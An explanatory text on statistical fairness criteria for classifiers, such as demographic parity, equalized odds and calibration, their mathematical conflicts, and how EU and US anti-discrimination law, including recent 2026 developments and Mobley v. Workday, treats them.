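For y = +, each side is a true positive rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier accepts. For y = −, each side is a false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom it accepts. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. At a bank, this means that among applicants who would repay, men and women have the same chance of a loan. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the same holds among applicants who would default.

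Predictive parity reverses the condition:

P(Y = + | Ŷ = +, m) = P(Y = + | Ŷ = +, f).

Each side is the classifier's precision, the share of accepted people who have a positive label. Under predictive parity, acceptance is equally strong evidence of a positive label in both groups. If accepted men repaid more often than accepted women, the bank would have a reason to trust the accepted men more.

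Calibration by group extends this idea to a score R:

P(Y = + | R = r, s) = r for every score r and group s.

Under calibration, for example, 70% of the women with a score of 70% should have a positive label, and so should 70% of the men with that score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

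Decisions based on a calibrated score and a cutoff can still violate predictive parity. Suppose a bank accepts everyone with a score above 50%. Half of the accepted men have a score of 90% and half have 60%, while all the accepted women have 60%. Then 75% of the accepted men will repay and only 60% of the accepted women.

Some of these ideas are older than machine learning. According to *Classification*, researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s.

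The rule "accept board applicants" shows how the criteria can give different results. It accepts applicants 1, 2, 3 and 10, all of whom got the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| True positive rate | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Accepted people with a positive label | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
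| Rejected people with a negative label | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The rule passes the twin test and satisfies predictive parity, but it violates demographic parity. It also violates equal opportunity, and therefore equalized odds. "Accept natives" also passes the twin test, and it satisfies demographic parity. But it violates equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 75% for men and 100% for women, and predictive parity, because its precision is 100% for men and 67% for women.

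A classifier that reproduced all ten labels would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, and it could do so without using sex. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that equalized odds always allows a perfectly accurate classifier. This is reasonable when the label is loan repayment. But here the labels are the employer's own decisions, so a classifier that copied a prejudiced employer's decisions exactly would also pass. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a reliable label and to use their criterion to find possible problems, not to prove fairness.

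### What passing the twin test guarantees

Passing the twin test guarantees demographic parity if the sensitive attribute S is independent of the features X. A rule g that ignores S has an acceptance rate of Σ g(x) · P(x | s) in group s. Under independence, P(x | s) is the same in every group, so the acceptance rates are equal.

But independence between sex and the features doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, half of each group have a degree, and the employer accepts everyone with a degree.

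| | Suitable, with a degree | Suitable, without a degree | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| Women | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |

The employer ignores sex and accepts 50 men and 50 women. Half of the applicants of each sex are suitable, but the employer accepts fewer of the suitable women than of the suitable men, because a degree is evidence of suitability only for men. Equal error rates are guaranteed for every rule that ignores sex only if the features are independent of sex among people with the same label.

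Calibration can even require a classifier to fail the twin test. In the rugby example, the employer hired 70% of the men and 30% of the women, whether or not they mentioned rugby. Any score that ignores sex gives some men and women the same number, although the employer hired the men with that number far more often. To be calibrated for both sexes, a score must give every man 70% and every woman 30%, which reproduces the employer's prejudice.

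The conflict disappears if people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label regardless of sex. The score P(+ | x), which doesn't use sex, is then calibrated for both groups. So if a score that doesn't use sex is badly calibrated for women, either the features leave out something that matters or the labels are biased, and we can't tell which from the calibration figures alone.

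### Separate cutoffs

Hardt and colleagues achieve equal opportunity by giving each group its own cutoff. Suppose a bank's credit score ignores sex. Of every 100 men who would repay, 60 score at least 700. Of every 100 women who would repay, 40 score at least 700 and another 20 score from 650 to 699. With a cutoff of 700 for everyone, the bank passes the twin test, but its true positive rate is 60% for men and 40% for women. If it lowers the women's cutoff to 650, both rates are 60%, but it fails the twin test because it refuses a man with a score of 680 and lends to a woman with the same record.

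Equalized odds is harder to achieve. Suppose that with these separate cutoffs, the bank lends to 10% of the men who would default and 20% of the women who would. One way to equalize these rates as well is to apply the cutoff to only 80% of the men, chosen at random. The bank lends to another 12% of men whatever their score and refuses the remaining 8%. The men's true positive rate is then 0.8 × 60% + 12% = 60%, and their false positive rate is 0.8 × 10% + 12% = 20%. Both match the women's only because the bank makes worse decisions about men, and no woman is better off.

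Hardt and colleagues reply that this gives the bank an incentive to collect data that predict repayment better for women. That may work in the long run, but it doesn't help a man the bank turns down at random today.

They also tested different cutoffs on American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They imagined a lender that makes a profit on people with more than an 82% chance of avoiding a serious late payment. The best single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than others. Cutoffs that satisfied equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under demographic parity, black people who would not default were more likely to qualify than others who would not.

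Using different cutoffs for different groups does not always treat matched people unequally, because the cutoffs can cancel out a bonus that the score gives one group. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that show why an auditor can't tell from the results alone whether matched people are treated equally.

| | Most accurate score | Best score that satisfies equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
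| Groups repay at different rates, and financial activity is related to group only through repayment | Financial activity plus an adjustment for group | Financial activity alone |
| Repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier | Wealth alone | Wealth plus an adjustment for group |

Equalized odds removes the use of group membership in the top row and introduces it in the bottom row. Yet Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that groups, labels and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two situations. An auditor therefore cannot tell from these data alone whether the score passes the twin test, and has to know what goes into the score or run it on matched people.

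### Closing the gap without seeing the attribute

If a developer trains a classifier to accept men and women at equal rates but doesn't give the finished model sex as an input, the classifier passes the twin test. However, it may reward irrelevant traits, such as long hair in Lipton and colleagues' invented hiring data. In that example, women's hiring rate rose from 26% of men's to 105%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

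They found the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. Men's and women's admission rates were within 1% of each other, so they added a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint and tested it on half of the applications.

The other features, such as country of origin and areas of interest, were only weakly related to gender. Given a random man and a random woman, a model that used these features correctly identified which was which only 59% of the time. Even so, the constraint tended to help applicants whose features were more typical of women and hurt those whose features were more typical of men. It changed the prediction from admission to rejection for 43 students, including five women, all with features more typical of men.

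Without the constraint, the classifier admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constraint could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means demographic parity. The separate cutoffs match the accuracy of the constrained classifier.

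| Data | Sensitive attribute | No correction | Constraint | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constraint moved the rates further apart in two of the five data sets. Separate cutoffs came at least as close to parity as the constraint did in all five, but their result on income was by far the furthest from parity. These are mainly tests of technique, because a prediction that someone will default or leave a job is hardly a benefit. Lipton and colleagues also note that the constraint relies on an approximation, so a better method of the same type might do better.

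Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on that approximation. Once we fix how many men and women to accept, the most accurate classifier accepts those in each group with the highest chance of a positive label. A classifier that doesn't take sex as an input can at best match this accuracy. If its features reveal sex completely, it can reconstruct sex and still treat men and women differently. Developers who leave sex out also have an incentive to add features that predict only sex.

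Lipton and colleagues therefore argue for using the attribute openly. Separate cutoffs are more accurate and never put a less promising woman ahead of a more promising one. A developer can also lower the women's cutoff without raising the men's, so that no woman loses a place. Policymakers can see and debate the size of the preference, which is harder when it depends on a setting inside a training algorithm.

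The main objection to separate cutoffs is that they openly give a man and a woman with the same record different answers. They keep the ranking within each group, but a man may lose a place to a woman with a lower chance of success. Everyone also has to disclose the sensitive attribute. The cutoffs are optimal only if the estimated chances are accurate, and that is doubtful for small groups. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that separate cutoffs may correct for past discrimination in some settings and count as discrimination in others.

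They make a strong case against pursuing demographic parity while hiding the attribute, but not against the twin test itself. The original classifier in the hair example, which considered only work experience, also passed the twin test. An employer who thinks experience is a good reason to hire someone can keep that classifier and accept the gap.

### Why the group criteria conflict with one another

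Even an employer willing to abandon the twin test could not satisfy all the group criteria. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive label. Let FPR be the false positive rate, PPV the precision, and FNR the miss rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier misses. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these numbers always satisfy

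FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of n people. The classifier finds np(1 − FNR) of those with a positive label. For each of these true positives, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the n(1 − p) people with a negative label gives the formula.

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

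| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive label | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| People with a negative label | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Here a positive prediction means "high risk", which defendants want to avoid. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

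Both were right. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Under the formula, if precision and miss rates were equal, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widens the difference.

Chouldechova shows how such a difference can affect prison sentences. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. With the false positive rates of 20% and 5% in the table, people who would not reoffend serve an average of 1.8 months longer in the group with the higher base rate than in the other group.

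Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. A score can be calibrated by group and also meet two "balance" conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The balance conditions require that people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and that people with negative labels do too.

A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of people with positive labels and c that of people with negative labels. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

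p = pa + (1 − p)c, or p(1 − a) = (1 − p)c.

If a is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = c/(1 − a). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If a is 1, then c must be 0, so prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can approximately hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate, then

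acceptance gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

The gap is therefore zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier accepts people with positive and negative labels equally often, which would make it useless for predicting the label.

These results hold whether or not the classifier uses the sensitive attribute, so they apply whether it passes or fails the twin test. But they depend on the recorded base rates. If reoffending is measured by new arrests, and the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the police. The results would still hold, but equal precision would be weaker evidence that the program treats people fairly.

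### Is the conflict with individual fairness only apparent?

Suppose an employer equalizes acceptance rates for men and women, and a rejected man complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ, although many computer scientists would describe it as a conflict between group and individual fairness and look for a compromise.

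His main example is a college that considers applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Suppose the admissions panel thinks that unjust obstacles lower group A's scores by an average of 100 points. It could adopt a group criterion and require equal acceptance rates, or it could adopt an individual criterion and treat an applicant from group A with 1,500 points as similar to one from group B with 1,600. If the panel instead thinks the difference is due to personal choices, it could compare individuals by their raw scores or require calibration, a group criterion that allows unequal acceptance rates. The panel can therefore apply either belief about the cause through an individual or a group criterion.

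Binns is right that "individual" and "group" are poor names for the two sides. But this doesn't reconcile the twin test with demographic parity, because the twin test doesn't allow similarity to be adjusted. A college that adds 100 points for members of group A fails the test. Someone who thinks the obstacles are unjust may have good reason to accept that failure, but they are then choosing demographic parity over the twin test.

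The individual and group versions of the same belief can also diverge. Adding 100 points to group A's scores equalizes acceptance rates at every cutoff only if group A's score distribution is the other group's shifted down by 100 points. The adjustment also gives the same 100 points to a member of group A who faced no obstacles and to one who faced terrible ones.

Binns also points out that a classifier judges people by how others with similar features fared, even if it treats twins alike. It therefore doesn't judge each person on their own merits, which people sometimes say everyone deserves when they defend individual fairness. Someone whose circumstances don't appear in the data may need a human to look at their case.

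### Is one procedural criterion enough?

Hinsch argues that a single formal criterion, equal predictive values, settles whether a procedure is discriminatory. This criterion is stricter than predictive parity because it also requires negative predictions to be equally reliable across groups. "Accept board applicants" fails it because 50% of the men it rejects have a negative label, compared with 75% of the women it rejects.

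Hinsch argues that a decision maker such as a bank can't use a false positive rate directly to assess an applicant's risk of being misjudged, because it doesn't know who will repay. But it knows what the model predicted and can find out how often such predictions are correct. Hinsch adds that unequal error rates may come from a biased model or merely from different base rates.

The second point is correct if the positive and negative predictive values are both equal across the groups. Together with the base rate, these values determine how many people the classifier accepts and how many errors of each kind it makes, unless its predictions carry no information, so two groups with equal base rates would also have equal error rates. Predictive parity alone does not guarantee this. An employer who hired all 50 suitable men, only 5 of 50 suitable women and nobody unsuitable would have a precision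 of 100% for both sexes.

The point about knowledge is less convincing. We can calculate false positive rates afterwards. If a program labeled 20% of the defendants who stayed out of trouble high risk in one group and 5% in another, we can object even though we didn't know in advance who they would be. Hinsch discusses an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb, and says that security staff don't always have to act on what passengers know about themselves. That seems right for a single search. But the passenger could object to a screening system that stops innocent people from his group much more often than innocent people from other groups.

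Hinsch doesn't dismiss this complaint, but he treats unequal error rates as a matter of distributive justice (how benefits and burdens are shared) rather than of fair procedure. So he and the defenders of equalized odds may object to the same system but disagree about what to call the fault.

Hinsch disagrees more deeply with Calders and Žliobaitė, because he thinks sex may count for or against an applicant if it helps to predict performance. He would therefore allow a woman to receive a lower score than an equally qualified man. He assumes that the data are reliable and representative. Without that assumption, his criterion has the same weakness as equalized odds, because a classifier that exactly reproduces a prejudiced employer's decisions has predictive values of 100% for every group.

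Hinsch also worries that if several criteria are equally valid, companies will go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever suits them. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to choose the criterion. A regulator, for example, could require equal opportunity for loans and calibration for medical risk scores without claiming that either is the only valid criterion.

### The criteria compared

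The table includes the criteria from earlier sections. Those that use labels are only as good as the labels.

| Criterion | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Twin test | Predictions for people with the same features and different sensitive attributes | Proxies, and people who have no close counterpart in the other group |
| Individual fairness | Predictions for people whom a chosen measure counts as similar | Prejudice in the measure |
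| Counterfactual fairness | A person's prediction and the one they would have received with a different sensitive attribute | Mistakes in the causal model |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rates of whole groups | Whether the classifier accepts the right people, and whether it treats matched people alike |
| Conditional demographic parity | Acceptance rates among people who share an accepted explanation | Unfairness in the explanation |
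| Equal opportunity | Acceptance rates among people with positive labels | Errors about people with negative labels, and biased labels |
| Equalized odds | Acceptance rates among people with the same label | Unequal treatment of matched people, and biased labels |
| Predictive parity | How often acceptances are correct | Suitable people whom the classifier rejects, and biased labels |
| Calibration by group | How often people with the same score have a positive label | How well the score separates people within a group, and biased labels |

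## Which definition do anti-discrimination laws follow?

European and American law each have one rule that resembles the twin test and another that resembles the acceptance gap. But a classifier's result on either formula doesn't settle a legal case, because judges also ask why the organisation made the decision and whether it had a good enough reason.

### The European Union's two definitions

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive, covers work, education, housing and services. It bans direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, but allows a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The Council's *Concept of discrimination* (2000), an article of a second directive, defines direct and indirect discrimination in the same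 way for other grounds, such as religion. Colm O’Cinneide notes in *Key Concepts in EU Discrimination Legislation* that many people view direct discrimination as the "core" case.

A legitimate aim excuses direct discrimination by race only in narrow cases. For instance, a country may allow an employer to require a characteristic related to ethnic origin if the job really depends on it. The rules on age are looser.

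A variable can improve a lender's predictions without being "necessary". For example, a court may ask why a mortgage lender needs postcodes if the value of the house would work almost as well and exclude fewer people from a minority.

The directive also divides the burden of proof. If a rejected applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the organisation must prove that it did not discriminate. Countries may accept statistics as such facts. A bank may therefore have to explain its classifier if there is an acceptance gap.

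### The insurance ruling

Accurate statistics do not always excuse direct discrimination. Car insurers used to charge men more because male drivers have more accidents. Kamiran and Calders report that on 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that this would be illegal from 21 December 2012. In the case, known as Test-Achats, the Court struck down an exemption in a 2004 directive that had let countries allow different prices for men and women when insurers' statistics supported them.

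Kamiran and Calders cite the ruling as a reason to build classifiers without discrimination, and they measure discrimination by the acceptance gap. But the ruling is closer to the twin test, because it stops an insurer from charging a man more than a woman with the same record. It still lets insurers charge more for powerful cars, even if men own more of them and so pay more than women on average.

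### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers call the two kinds of discrimination disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, which requires no intent. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The power company had required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out many more black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

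The law review article *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps of such a case:

1. The applicant identifies a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by naming an alternative that meets the employer's needs without a significant effect, if the employer refused to adopt it.

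The employer whose classifier accepts everyone who mentions rugby would probably lose at the second step. If a classifier uses relevant features, the third step may matter more. Zafar and colleagues' method can search for the least unequal model that loses no more than a chosen amount of accuracy, and a rejected applicant could argue that the employer should have used the model it finds.

### The four-fifths rule

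In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for the first step. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of a harmful effect if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here is the calculation for the ten job applicants and two invented employers.

| Employer | Men hired | Women hired | Acceptance gap | Women's rate as a share of men's |
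|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the ten applicants | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50% |
| Selective company | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 20% |
| Warehouse that takes almost everyone | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 83% |

The warehouse's gap is almost four times the selective company's, but the warehouse is the only one of the three with a ratio above 80%. So a classifier may still be well below the four-fifths threshold after a developer has reduced Calders's measure to a few points.

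The rule is crude when there are few applicants. If the employer of the ten had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been 75% instead of 50%. The Guidelines therefore allow for chance in small samples, and also count a smaller difference as evidence if it is statistically significant.

### Where the formulas and the law part ways

The table below applies the two formulas to four classifiers and gives the question that a European court would probably ask about each.

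| Classifier | Passes the twin test for sex? | Acceptance gap? | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university requires 70 points from men and 80 from women | No | Yes | Does an exception allow this? |
| An employer accepts men for board jobs and women for jobs in education | No | No | Does an exception allow this? |
| An employer rejects everyone who applies for a job in education | Yes | Yes, 60 points | Is the rule justified? |
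| A bank accepts husbands and rejects wives, without using the column for sex | Yes | Yes | Is "wife" just another way of recording sex? |

Equal totals for men and women don't excuse an employer who accepts men for board jobs and women for education jobs. The Supreme Court took a similar view of disparate impact in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black candidates had failed the state's test at a higher rate than white candidates, and the state then promoted enough of the remaining black candidates to balance the totals. The Court rejected this defence.

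Judges can also consider what a feature such as "wife" means, even if it is recorded outside the sex column. In the 1990 *Dekker* case, the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A classifier that rejects pregnant applicants would pass the twin test if sex were not one of its inputs.

Reasons also matter in law. Suppose two American lenders refuse to lend in the same postcodes, one to keep out black customers and the other because the houses often flood. Their classifiers are identical, so they get the same result on every fairness formula, but the first lender is guilty of disparate treatment and the second may have a good defence.

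This supports Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's argument in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European judges decide cases by context, without fixed thresholds, and that computer scientists should supply consistent statistics and leave the judgement to the courts. Hilde Weerts and colleagues, including Calders's early co-author Pechenizkiy, also argued in 2023 that fairness metrics cannot replace a legal assessment.

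### May an organisation correct its results by group?

An employer that tries to close a gap between groups can discriminate by doing so. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion test on which white candidates did much better than black ones. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

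Müller (2023), in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'*, reads the ruling as allowing an employer to consider racial disparities while it designs a test, but not to alter the results by race afterwards. On this reading, adjusting a finished model's predictions is riskier than correcting the training data or the learning algorithm. The 1991 amendments also ban separate cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, so an American employer would find it very hard to defend the method of Kamiran, Karim and Zhang.

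Müller expects American courts to reject most corrections to data and algorithms as well, because the law increasingly forbids any use of protected attributes. He wrote this shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in June 2023. His prediction may go too far, because a classifier trained on reweighed data can treat matched people alike, and reweighing doesn't take away a result that anyone has already earned.

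European law allows more positive action, meaning measures that compensate a group for its disadvantages. Müller describes how the Court of Justice rejected strict quotas for women in *Kalanke* but allowed flexible ones in *Marschall*. In *Badeck*, it allowed public employers to give women priority in promotion where women were under-represented, if the candidates were equally qualified and the assessment considered everyone's personal situation. Müller concludes that pure demographic parity, which ignores qualifications, is hard to defend.

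For example, separate cutoffs of 30% for women and 70% for men would put applicant 7 ahead of applicant 4, whose score is much higher. If the scores measure qualifications, the two are not equally qualified. But *Badeck* allowed fixed numbers of interviews and traineeships for women, so the law may restrict a classifier less when it is used only to select people for interviews than when it is used to fill the posts.

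### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order (Federal Register, 2025) tells all federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones. It argues that the law presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and that this virtually forces employers to balance their workforces by race. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) adds that this stops businesses from hiring on merit.

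The order overstates what the law presumes, since an applicant must identify a specific practice and the employer can defend it. But the critics are right that the law can give employers a reason to equalize results across groups, because defending a test in court is expensive and equalizing results may be cheaper. New Haven discarded its test because it feared a lawsuit.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* supports disparate-impact liability and calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. The case for this liability is especially strong for classifiers. Under a law that requires intent, there may be nobody to hold liable for the rugby classifier's gap, because nobody decided that rugby players should get the jobs.

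The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. As quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion would allow liability only where unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Even on this view, an acceptance gap can be evidence of hidden disparate treatment.

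The EEOC then began to remove some of the tools for measuring gaps:

- In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex and race. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the agency considers these data unnecessary for enforcing the law.
- In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
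- It also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review notes that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

None of this changes Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and that applicants can still sue under federal and state law. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts more lawsuits from private applicants and state agencies as federal agencies withdraw.

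An American employer therefore can't safely choose the twin test and ignore the gap. The federal government is now unlikely to sue over a gap alone, but rejected applicants may. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion complicates employers' decisions on whether to keep testing for unintended bias. An employer that stops testing can't know whether it needs a less harmful alternative. One that tests and finds a gap would be safer removing irrelevant features for everyone than giving each group its own cutoff.

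### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American test of these rules for hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells such software to employers. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the judge rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's CV could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse, a historically black college.

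Workday told Reuters that its software looks only at qualifications and not at traits like race, age or disability (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). If that is true, the software passes the twin test for those traits, but that wouldn't rebut a claim about impact. In June 2026 the judge also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Software that penalises such a gap equally for everyone could still reject people who have been ill much more often than others.

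Workday also says that its customers make the decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court still accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of employers that had handed it part of their screening. If the plaintiffs win on this point, companies that sell classifiers will have their own reasons to measure gaps.

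Evidence is proving hard to get. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the court let Workday keep its internal bias tests confidential because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. But the court ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce reports, of the kind the EEOC wants to abolish, and said even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data don't include it. Workday also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used the disputed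 features and nearly 500 that didn't. This similarity is weak evidence about the software, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly failed to get jobs, whichever employers they applied to. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Sensitive data and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which privacy rules otherwise restrict, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and later delete it. Sex and age don't count as especially sensitive, so a provider can usually compare men and women without this exception. A flip test doesn't need it either, because a tester can invent the applicants.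 The exception therefore matters mainly for measuring acceptance gaps by ethnicity, religion or disability.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The equality directives are already in force, so a bank must be able to justify a credit model that puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage.
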